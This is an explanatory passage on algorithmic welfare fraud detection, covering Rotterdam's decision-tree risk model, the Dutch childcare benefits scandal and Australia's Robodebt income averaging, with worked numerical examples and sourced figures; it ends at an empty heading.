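The model relied on some variables far more than others. In 2021 the city's alderman for work and income published their relative importance, on a scale where age, the top variable, scores 100. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) includes a selection from that list. The time since the city had imposed a language requirement scored 15, the length of the current relationship 12, and being a woman 10. These figures show how much the model relied on a variable, but not whether the variable raised or lowered a person's score.

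Van Schie and colleagues object that almost all the variables describe who people are and how they live rather than what they did. Rotterdam answered that recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, so the city needs to find unreported changes before a large debt builds up. That is a fair reason to look at household records, but it doesn't explain why the city needed to know whether someone played sports.

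The city wrote in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, that the model did not process age or health status. The alderman's list contradicts this. The city removed several health variables in 2021 but kept age, the most important variable.

### How decision trees produce a score

A *decision tree* sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns each person a value at the end. Rotterdam's model combined 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, by a method called *gradient boosting*. The software builds the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, it adds up their values from all the trees and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

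A toy model with two trees and invented values shows the steps:

- **Tree 1:** Is the person under 30? If yes, add 0.4. If no, have they lived at their address for less than two years? If yes, add 0.1; if no, subtract 0.3.
- **Tree 2:** Has the person met the language requirement? If no, add 0.2. If yes, do they have children? If yes, add 0.1; if no, subtract 0.2.

In this example, Tree 2 starts with language because Tree 1 underestimated the number of recorded violations among people who hadn't met the requirement.

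A 27-year-old who hasn't met the requirement gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A childless 45-year-old who has met it, and who has lived at the same address for ten years, gets −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5. The usual conversion is:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))**

This gives the 27-year-old a score of 0.65 and the 45-year-old a score of 0.38. If the 45-year-old had a child, the total would rise to −0.2 and the score to 0.45. A child would make no difference to the 27-year-old's score, because Tree 2 takes children into account only for people who have met the language requirement. The full model's 500 trees contain many such interactions, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's.

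This makes a score hard to explain to the person being scored. The Dutch nonprofit Algorithm Audit convened a committee of researchers, ombudsman staff and an alderman from another city to study the case. The committee's advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), concluded that the city could justify a selection only in statistical terms, such as how many trees had picked someone out because of their age. The committee recommended simpler methods that would let a city tell people they were selected because of their age range and household type. Recipients could check and dispute a reason like that.

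The city treated the top 10 percent of scores, or 3,000 people, as high risk, but investigated only about 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest scorers a year. It could skip people it had examined recently. It chose others at random or by theme, such as single men in a particular neighbourhood. In total it investigated up to 6,000 people a year, and the model picked at most a third of them.

### Learning from past investigations

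To build the model, the city needed examples of people who had and hadn't broken the rules, but it had these only for people it had already investigated. The training data covered 12,707 such people, about half of whom were labeled as cases where investigators had found something unlawful. Investigators found violations in only about 21 percent of a random sample of recipients.

The training labels didn't separate fraud from honest mistakes. If people with poor Dutch misunderstand the reporting rules more often, the trees will link poor Dutch with violations, and officials may then take a high score as a sign of dishonesty. Gemeente Rotterdam told its council in *Een pakkans van 100%* (2023) that staff handling individual cases do consider whether a person knew, or should have known, about the mistake.

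Some groups were almost absent from the dataset. People under 27 made up about 7 percent of recipients, so a representative dataset of this size would have included roughly 880 of them, but this one had 52. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and being young raised a person's score.

Past investigations can also distort a model when they cover some groups more than others. In a hypothetical example, people in two groups break the rules at the same rate, but investigators check three times as many people in group A as in group B, choosing at random within each.

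| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who broke the rules | 100 | 100 |
| People investigated | 300 | 100 |
| Violations found | 30 | 10 |
| Violations found per 100 people in the group | 3 | 1 |
| Violations found per 100 investigations | 10 | 10 |

A model trained on counts of detected cases, with everyone else treated as honest, will rate group A as three times as risky as group B. If the city divides its next 400 checks in proportion to that risk, it will again make 300 checks in group A and 100 in group B. It will again find 30 violations and 10, and the new data will appear to confirm the model. The result is worse if the city checks the people with the highest risk scores first. All 400 checks will go to group A and find 40 violations, and a model trained on that year's cases will score group B as though nobody in it breaks the rules.

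Dutch politicians knew about this danger while Rotterdam was using its model. In a debate during the 2017-18 session of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a speaker said that extra checks in a district with many migrants might find a lot of fraud, but that there could be just as much in districts nobody was checking.

Rotterdam avoided the simplest form of this error by training the model only on people it had investigated. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where the two groups look the same. But that comparison works only if investigators choose people in the same way in both groups. Suppose they choose group A's 300 at random and group B's 100 after tips from neighbours, and 40 percent of the tips are right. They will find violations in 10 percent of group A's investigations and 40 percent of group B's, and the model will rate group B as four times as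 risky. Rotterdam's training data mixed random checks, anonymous tips and themed checks. The city declined to give details of how it had selected people, so outsiders can't tell how large this distortion was.

The cleanest remedy is to train only on people chosen at random, but 1,000 random checks in Rotterdam would find about 210 violations and put the other 790 people through an investigation that found nothing. Cities can also weight each case by the inverse of the person's chance of being investigated. In the table, each violation found in group A would then count as 3.3 cases and each one in group B as 10, which brings both groups back to 100. This works only if everyone has some chance of being investigated and the city knows what that chance was, which is seldom possible with tips. El Aazani and colleagues advise cities to keep running random checks alongside any model, so that staff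 can look for bias, and to change the risk profiles from time to time.

### Changing one fact at a time

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam shared the code behind its algorithm. After months of negotiation, and facing a possible court case, it also released the model file. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but it had accidentally left the real data, without names or postcodes, in the file containing the charts.

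Because they had the model and the data, the journalists could run a test that outsiders rarely can. They made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, changed nothing else, and scored both copies. Any difference between a person's two scores could come only from gender.

People were 1.25 times as likely to land in the high-risk group when the journalists set everyone's gender to female as when they set it to male. The gap in average scores between women and men was smaller in the unaltered data because other characteristics partly offset the effect of gender. Poor Dutch had a larger effect. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk when the journalists set all the language variables to poor as when they set them to good. For parents, the test showed a smaller effect than the unaltered data. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk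 group by a factor of 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the parents' over-representation therefore came from other characteristics, such as past relationships.

The journalists also combined characteristics into profiles they called archetypes. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed the profile step by step into "Sara", a single mother short of money. The Pulitzer Center gives the profile's rank among 30,000 people at each step, where a higher number means a higher risk.

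| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 16,815 |
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The high-risk group started at about rank 27,000, so only the last change moved Sara into it. The ranking is approximate because the journalists simulated the other people's scores from an average and spread that the city supplied. Changing the facts about Sara in a different order would also give different steps, because the model's decision trees combine those facts.

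A second archetype, "Yusef", was an Arabic-speaking migrant who shared a flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood. He moved up 11,931 places in total, slightly more than Sara's 11,902. When the journalists gave everyone in the dataset the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model rated more than 26 percent as high-risk, over five times the share for the opposite profile, a single Dutch man.

### Small differences and a strict cutoff

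The gender test changed average scores by only about 0.02, but this had a noticeable effect because the city ranked people and set a cutoff near the top. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analysed strict ranking when a public service is scarce. One of their examples used shelter data from a North American city, with enough housing for 5 percent of the homeless population. Putting families first gave refugees a 26 percent better chance of housing than non-refugees, because refugees were more likely to be in families. Reserving a share of the housing for each category cut that advantage to 13 percent. They also found that under strict ranking the relative gap between groups can grow very large as places become scarcer.

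Their paper is about help that people want, but similar arithmetic applies to investigations. Suppose that scores in two groups of equal size follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. People in that group are then about 1.4 times as likely to be in the top 10 percent, and 1.6 times as likely to be in the top 3.3 percent, which in Rotterdam would be 1,000 people. Cutting the number of investigations therefore lowers everyone's risk but can divide the burden less evenly between the groups. Investigating some people chosen at random from every part of the ranking would reduce this imbalance and supply the data on low scorers that the training set lacked.

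### What the experiment could not settle

Even an accurate model would give young recipients higher scores if they broke the reporting rules more often. To test whether the model was wrong about a group, the journalists needed to know which people in the data had broken the rules, but the city refused to tell them, citing privacy. Without that information, they couldn't calculate a false positive rate for each group. People who later tested Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer model and a Dutch student-grant model tried to calculate these rates.

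The journalists' test had other limits. The training data didn't represent the people on benefits, though a synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results. Changing one fact about a person could create an implausible profile, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The journalists tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021, which shared about 70 percent of its variables with the first version.

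None of this justifies the language variables. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, considers it indirect discrimination on grounds of origin to select people as high-risk because of their language. Rotterdam also came to regard these variables as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. El Aazani and colleagues say low literacy may well indicate a risk of mistakes. They would give a city more room to use it to find people who need help with their paperwork, but they reject using it to choose people for a stressful check. They accept age as a criterion, but Rotterdam's data included only 52 people under 27, which was little evidence for relying on age as heavily as its model did.

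### Was it "essentially random guessing"?

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better than random selection at predicting violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, looked at the city's performance curve and called the model "essentially random guessing", though her assessment is closer to the city's than it sounds.

If the 50 percent is the increase in the share of checks that find a violation, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 violations and 1,000 checks chosen by the model about 315. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong, would fall from 79 percent to about 69 percent. So the model was better than chance, and Mitchell's phrase is too strong if taken literally.

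The curve Mitchell examined compares the share of violators that a model flags with the share of innocent people it flags. Flagging a tenth of recipients at random would include 10 percent of each group. On the same assumption, the tenth that Rotterdam's model scored highest would include 15 percent of the violators and nearly 9 percent of everyone else. That is close to chance, whereas the British model for benefit advances was about three times as effective as random selection.

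The labels don't show how many of the extra 105 violations per 1,000 checks were honest mistakes, so it's hard to judge whether they were worth finding. To find them, the city scored 30,000 people on intimate details and directed more of its checks at some groups than at others. The city also didn't know whether the model improved on its older methods. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city didn't evaluate whether its algorithms outperformed the methods they replaced.

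### What happened after a flag

Gemeente Rotterdam, the city government, maintains that a re-examination is a general check carried out when it has received no sign that anything is wrong, rather than a fraud investigation. The model never determined whether someone should lose money, because an income consultant reviewed each case and followed the same procedure however the person had been selected.

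*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), by the Pulitzer Center, WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, tells of Imane, a mother of three whom the model ranked as high-risk. In October 2021, a few weeks after abdominal surgery, she went to an interview with her rental contract, copies of her passports and months of bank statements that she had printed at a library. The investigators told her she had brought the wrong statements and pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefit until she sent the right statements two days later.

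In 2021 the model selected Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill 61-year-old woman, for investigation. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her birthday. After more than five months, investigators found no wrongdoing. Some investigations included home visits. On one visit, investigators went through a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

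People whom the city selected by other means could fare just as badly. The city investigated Oran, a man in his thirties with health problems, in a themed check of single men. It decided to withhold €6,000 from his benefits over a loan from a relative, although he had documented the loan as asked. He cleared his name after two appeals and got the money back. He then requested his risk scores, which took five months to arrive and put him in the top 15 percent.

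Rotterdam stopped using the model after the audit office's criticism and was choosing people at random by early 2023. It later gave up on a replacement because it couldn't rule out bias. It had also relaxed its rules on money from friends and family and on adults sharing a home. The number of benefit penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021, when the city was still using the model.

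## Penalties before proof: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In Rotterdam, a high risk score led to an interview, after which an official decided whether to cut someone's benefit. But when the Dutch tax authority's model flagged a family receiving the national childcare benefit, the authority stopped the payments before examining the file. Over more than a decade, it made tens of thousands of parents repay benefit they had already spent on childcare, often because of small paperwork mistakes, and labelled many of them fraudsters. The affair became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

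### One family's claim

The benefit began in 2005 and pays part of the childcare bill for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the authority policed it, using a report by the Dutch data protection regulator and the findings of a parliamentary inquiry. In an invented example of the process, a mother on a low income has a child in a nursery that charges €8,000 a year. The benefit covers 96%, the highest rate, so she receives €7,680 and pays the remaining €320.

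1. **Payment in advance.** The authority pays her €640 a month and works out her exact entitlement later. If it has paid too much, she must return the difference.
2. **Scoring.** When she renews her claim, the model gives it a risk score. The authority approves low-scoring applications automatically, but hers scores high and goes to an official.
3. **Suspension.** The €640 stops at once. The nursery still charges about €667 a month, of which she had been paying €27.
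4. **Demand for evidence.** The official asks her to prove that she is entitled to the benefit. She sends what she has, and the authority replies that it is not enough. When she asks what is missing, nobody tells her.
5. **Repayment.** The official notices that nobody signed one page of last year's nursery contract. The authority reduces her benefit for that year to zero and demands all €7,680 immediately, in one sum.

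At no stage has the authority shown that the child was not at the nursery.

Real cases could last much longer. The authority reclaimed large amounts from one mother in 2007 and from 2011 to 2017, and in November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled on a claim by her children. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that she had to repay some of the money directly and that the authority took the rest out of her other benefits, including those for rent and health insurance. The court found that the mounting reclaims had put the family in severe financial distress, and that the state could have foreseen this. It held the state liable to the children as well as to their mother, but stressed that the case was exceptional and did not settle the claims of other victims' children.

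### How the model scored applications

The authority introduced its *risk classification model* in 2013. The model contained several dozen risk factors, each with a weight, and an application collected points for every factor that applied to it:

**risk score = sum of the weights of the factors that apply**

The developers built the model by comparing past applications that the authority had classed as correct with ones it had classed as incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model also had a self-learning element, which could change how it scored people without a programmer rewriting it.

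The authority described the model as a tool for supervision and for finding inaccuracies, and did not call it fraud detection. Amnesty International uses that term because the authority's policy documents listed supervision as a way to catch abuse early, and because the official who received a high-scoring application could label it fraudulent.

One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Suppose, with invented weights, that two parents each have nine points from other factors, that lacking Dutch citizenship adds two, and that officials review every application with ten points or more. They would review the non-Dutch parent's application and approve the Dutch parent's without review, although the two are otherwise identical.

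In August 2021 the government told Amnesty that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this. Asking whether applicants are Dutch divides them by nationality, even though it treats a Ghanaian and a German alike, and an item in a risk score exists only to change the total. The government could have argued more strongly that citizenship matters for eligibility, since foreign parents must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive the benefit, but an official can settle that by checking their residence status. After that check, their citizenship is no reason to doubt their nursery contract. The data protection regulator had already found the practice unlawful and discriminatory in 2020, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data.

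The size of the effect is less certain. Amnesty worked from official documents rather than the model, so unlike journalists in Rotterdam, it could not change one fact at a time and measure the result. The government has admitted that the authority was more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality, but that admission covers the authority's other methods as well as the model.

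The official who reviewed an application did not know why it had scored high. The reason might have been a change in the family's circumstances or that the mother was Moroccan, and the official could not discount the second. The model added up points, which is much easier to explain than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees, so the authority could presumably have shown officials which factors had contributed. But the model only partly explains why parents were given no explanation, because an official who rejected a parent's evidence must have known what was wrong with it.

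### Small mistakes and large debts

Under the authority's rules, a family could lose the whole benefit if a signature was missing or if the parent paid their own share late or incompletely. If the mother in the example had paid €100 less than her €320 share, the authority could have reclaimed €7,680.

Another rule determined how she could repay it. The authority refused instalment plans to anyone whose debt it attributed to "deliberate intent or gross negligence". It applied this label automatically, without checking intent, to parents it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. The €3,000 threshold, which the authority was in effect using to judge parents' honesty, existed to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

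Both rules were harsher on poorer families, because the benefit covered up to 96% of their childcare costs but only 33.3% of the costs of high-income families. The table shows two families who have the same nursery bill and make the same mistake. The incomes and the bill are invented.

| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €20,000 | €150,000 |
| Nursery bill | €8,000 | €8,000 |
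| Share covered by the benefit | 96% | 33.3% |
| Amount to repay | €7,680 | €2,664 |
| Repayment as a share of income | 38% | 1.8% |
| Over the €3,000 threshold? | Yes | No |

The poorer family owes nearly three times as much as the richer one. Its debt equals more than four months of its income, while the richer family's equals about a week's. If officials have marked both as fraudsters, only the poorer family loses the right to pay in instalments. A low-income family reached the €3,000 threshold for that label once its nursery bill passed €3,125, while a high-income family reached it at about €9,000.

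Even if the poorer family is only returning what it received, as a defender of the rules could argue, it no longer has the money. It used the money to pay the nursery, and it qualified for the higher rate because it could not afford the bill.

The authority also had a financial reason to reclaim as much as possible, because it had to show that its fraud detection methods, including the model, recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, since an unfounded accusation brought in as much money as a sound one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the authority could also reclaim more from a poor family over the same missing signature, because poorer families received larger benefits.

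### Searches by nationality

Officials also used nationality outside the model, in searches for organised fraud. When they suspected fraud by some people with links to a particular country, they looked up everyone of that nationality in their database and gathered more information about them. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. About 98% of those applicants were not part of the alert.

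Organised benefit fraud did exist, and people who commit it together often know each other, so it is reasonable to look for applicants who share an address, a bank account or a childminding agency with a suspect. A shared nationality is much weaker evidence, because two Ghanaians in different cities may have nothing else in common. The authority still treated it as a possible sign of an organised group, and officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Selection of this kind has continued since the scandal, and in 2026 a Dutch state commission called on the government to stop profiling.

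### The model, the law and the courts

Amnesty, which concentrated on the model, describes it as a small but important part of the scandal. This is a narrower claim than the story people often tell, in which an algorithm ruined families.

Much of the harm happened without the model. The authority began demanding repayment from the mother in the Hague case six years before it introduced the model. An early report on the affair, published by the National Ombudsman in 2017, concerned 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud, not because of their individual scores.

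The official definition of a victim does not depend on the model either. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the minister responsible for compensation, lists five signs that the authority was biased against a parent:

- It stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It demanded too broad a range of documents.
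- It subjected the parent to a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It did not ask for information that was evidently missing.
- It refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

An authority that chose families by lottery could have done all five.

Parliament's first inquiry, which reported in December 2020 under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed several branches of the state. Parliament had passed a law with no exception for hardship. The tax authority interpreted it as requiring full repayment whenever a parent could not account for all the costs. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that interpretation for years, so parents who appealed generally lost.

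In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the authority could reduce the benefit in proportion to what the parent had paid. For the mother who was €100 short, the benefit would cover 96% of €7,900 instead of €8,000, and she would have to repay €96. The law had not changed between the demand for €7,680 and the ruling that would have reduced it to €96, so it is hard to blame either the legislation alone or the software.

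Political pressure encouraged the harsh reading. The government had been tightening its policy on childcare benefit fraud since 2011. In 2013 Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians into the country to register at an address and collect benefits, and members of parliament demanded tougher checks. In 2016 and 2017 four public advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly drive people into serious debt, but the government took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem. A second parliamentary inquiry examined three decades of fraud policy and other systems such as SyRI, which combined government databases to look for fraud. Its February 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

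In the formula for an honest person's expected cost, the model affected the chance of a false flag, and the rules determined the cost of one. If the authority had kept the rules but chosen families at random, it would still have ruined people over missing signatures, though it would have spread the harm more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents. If it had kept the model but asked for €96 instead of €7,680, foreign parents would still have faced discriminatory checks, but few would have lost their homes. The rules and the courts therefore explain more of the size of the harm, while the model and the nationality searches help explain why migrant families suffered so much of it. The ministry's counts of victims do not separate the parents whom the model selected from the rest, so neither share can be measured.

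### Victims, children and the cost of redress

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Not all of these victims had been accused of fraud. Some qualified, for example, because the authority had wrongly refused to let them pay in instalments.

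A recognised victim's damages include 25% of the amount wrongly lost and €500 for every six months the problem lasted. For the mother in the example, after ten years, that would be €1,920 plus €10,000. Adding the original €7,680 brings the total to €19,600. However, the government pays at least €30,000, and about 60% of victims have received exactly that. The average is about €40,400.

The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, the government told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only about €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation. The operation also includes help with debts, payments for further losses and support for children. At its peak, the organisation that assesses parents employed the equivalent of more than 2,300 full-time staff. In October 2026 the budget was heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's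 *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The government wants to finish paying compensation by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that date, and each further year costs about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

The state has treated its own delays far more leniently than it treated parents' delays. By the end of 2025, courts had set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them (79%). The office owes parents a penalty payment when it misses a deadline, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties were no longer an effective incentive.

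Money can do little for families whose children were taken away. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, has found that the authorities removed more than 2,000 children of recognised victims from their homes from 2015 onwards. The figure does not show how many of them would have stayed at home without the scandal. In 2022 the office compared victims with similar families and found no evidence that the benefit problems had made child protection measures more likely, although other statisticians have criticised its method. Debt, eviction and stress can plausibly lead to a child's removal from a struggling family, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute every removal to the tax authority.

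The government accepts that the two kinds of intervention made each other worse. Its letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026) describes how state actions piled up, beginning with the wrongful reclaims. But the government has for now dropped a promised reassessment of all the files on these child removals, which angered parents and children interviewed for EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). One couple had recently got their two daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from a foster family.

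### The disputed 20,000

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the government had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the report, which drew on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos. If the number is right, nearly half of the recognised victims received €30,000 or more by mistake, at a cost of at least €600 million.

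The dispute is over whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The government had recognised many parents because the authority apparently had not, which would have given them no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that the authority had records of such letters. Successive ministers blocked use of the records, partly because people assumed they were incomplete and partly because ministers did not want to be seen disbelieving parents again. Earlier in 2026 the government's auditors confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

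The Ministry of Finance did not explicitly deny the report at first, but in July it called the report incorrect and incomplete. The records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. A parent who received one could still have been a victim on other grounds, such as an excessive demand for documents. A letter is therefore not proof that a parent was not a victim, but that is a poor reason to ignore the letters, because the records could have helped to test parents' statements that no letter came.

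The ministry also cannot offer a better number, since it did not record which parents it had recognised because of a missing letter. It says it could find out only by reassessing everyone, including hearing each parent's story. It refuses to do that because it promised parents certainty and does not want to delay the operation further, so parents who received money in error can keep it. But according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the decision to ignore the warnings also delayed help for people the state had treated unjustly.

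Compensation reversed the original burden of proof. In the 2010s a missing document counted against the parent, but in compensation cases the state lost if the letter was missing from the parent's file, even though it often had a record of the letter elsewhere. This was reasonable, since the state had caused the problem and kept the files. It did not favour every parent, though. Of the parents whom the government eventually recognised, 14,805, or a third, had failed a quick initial check and had to wait for a fuller assessment. The government was apparently rejecting real victims and accepting other parents by mistake during the same years.

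The government uses the letter records when a parent objects to a decision or goes to court. A parent who contests a rejection may therefore face evidence that nobody consulted when the government accepted other parents. To respond, the parent may need a copy of the file, which can run to more than a thousand pages and took an average of 91 days to arrive in 2025.

Parents who want compensation for further losses, such as a lost job or home, now carry more of the burden again. The government offers fixed amounts for common kinds of damage. In March 2026 it told the Tweede Kamer that it would not assume any such damage where a parent had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, unless the parent supplied extra evidence. Parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but they must show how large the loss was and that the benefit problems probably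 caused it. Claims for damages normally require this, and a government would understandably want it after the 20,000. But it means parents must reconstruct the causes of a bankruptcy or an illness from papers that may be more than ten years old.

The ministry's own online service for these claims can make an offer within a month, but four in five parents choose an independent foundation that listens to their account and uses it to calculate the damage, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target. Its settlements up to March averaged more than €76,000, on top of the basic compensation.

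## Data matches treated as debts: Robodebt and later cases

Dutch parents often lost their childcare benefit over a missing document that they should have had at the time, such as a signed nursery contract. In Australia, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme from 2015 to 2019 that became known as Robodebt. Officials asked people for payslips from jobs they had left as much as six years earlier, and billed those who couldn't produce them. The scheme's central calculation divided a year's income by 26 to get a fortnightly average.

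### From a tax record to a debt

The department paid benefits under the name Centrelink. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and once those earnings passed a threshold, Centrelink reduced that fortnight's payment. Employers reported the same earnings to the Australian Taxation Office, but they only had to give one total for the year. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry into the scheme, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describe what the department did with the two sets of records:

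1. **Match.** The department gave the tax office the identities of people who had received benefits, and the tax office sent back their yearly earnings.
2. **Average.** The department spread those earnings evenly over the fortnights of the year, which is called *income averaging*.
3. **Compare.** For each fortnight, its system compared the average with the amount the person had reported. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported.
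4. **Ask.** The department wrote to the person and directed them to a website. There they could confirm the yearly total, or supply payslips or bank statements showing what they had earned each fortnight.
5. **Raise a debt.** If the person didn't reply or couldn't supply fortnightly figures, the department recalculated their benefit from the averaged income and demanded the difference.
6. **Recover the money.** The department could withhold up to 15% of a current recipient's payments. It could also take tax refunds, hire debt collectors, or stop the person from leaving the country.

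It could also add a 10% penalty, according to a passage from the official inquiry reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, a group representing independent contractors.

In an invented example, with amounts in Australian dollars, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. Then her job ends, and for the other 13 she receives benefit, earns nothing and reports that. Her employer correctly tells the tax office that she earned $26,000. The income test in this example ignores the first $104 a fortnight, then reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

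| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Overpayment inferred | None | $522.60 |

The last figure comes from applying the income test to the imaginary $1,000:

**0.5 × (254 − 104) + 0.6 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = $522.60**

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $6,793.80, or $7,473.18 with the penalty. She really owes nothing.

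The tax office's total and Centrelink's fortnightly reports are both correct in this example, and the debt comes entirely from the assumption used to combine them. A second woman who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the last 13 fortnights and reported no earnings would really owe $6,793.80. The two women's tax records would be identical, so Centrelink could tell the cases apart only by checking when each woman earned the money.

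The online step could also catch people who answered honestly. The first woman might log in, see her earnings listed as $26,000, and confirm the figure because it was right. If she gave no fortnightly breakdown, the department would use the yearly figure alone to calculate her debt.

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, examined government data on people's incomes. According to ANU Reporter, the university's magazine, he found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income while Robodebt was running, and that significant numbers received benefits for only part of a financial year. Averaging would do little harm to a person whose hours varied slightly, but it does the most damage to people who move between work and benefits within a year.

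Students were especially at risk of false debts because, as Whiteford notes in an article for Austaxpolicy, the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finished a degree in November and started a full-time job in December would have half a year's wages spread back over the months of study. Australian governments had also changed the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, and those who did were among the most likely to receive a false debt.

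### Who had to find the payslips

The party that bears the *burden of proof* must produce the evidence that settles a question, and loses if that evidence is missing. Under the older procedure, the department bore most of this burden.

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to the official inquiry's description, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff chose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to say what it had paid and when. The department could raise a debt only after this process.

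In 2009-10 the recipient or employer cleared up about 25.5% of discrepancies by showing that the benefit had been correct. Most discrepancies held up when properly checked, so data matching was a reasonable way to find cases worth investigating. But even among the files that looked worst, treating matches as debts without checking them would have given debts to the one in four people whose benefit had been correct.

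From November 2016 the department stopped having an officer verify the income. This had been the slow part of the work, so the department could now handle far more cases. It went from 20,000 cases a year to sending between 10,000 and 20,000 compliance letters a week, 26 to 52 times as many. If only a quarter of these were unfounded, as before, between 2,500 and 5,000 people a week would have had to disprove a debt that didn't exist. The true number was probably higher, because the department no longer limited itself to the most suspicious files.

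Officials presented the change as a convenience. A deputy secretary told senators that the department had always gone to the individual first and was now trying to save everyone from having to approach employers. Both procedures did begin with a question to the recipient, which is sensible because people usually know when they worked. The department also came to accept bank statements, which are easier to find than old payslips.

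When a recipient couldn't provide a payslip, the old procedure was to call the employer, but under Robodebt the recipient was given a debt. The Senate committee pointed out that the department had legal powers to demand employment records, which former employees lacked. A café that closed in 2013 might ignore a letter from a former dishwasher, but it would have had to answer the government. The Illawarra Legal Centre, which advises people on benefits, told the inquiry that the purpose was to transfer the cost of administration to recipients.

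Failing to reply was also poor evidence of guilt, because many people first heard of the supposed discrepancy when a debt notice arrived and had no earlier chance to explain it.

### What the government knew

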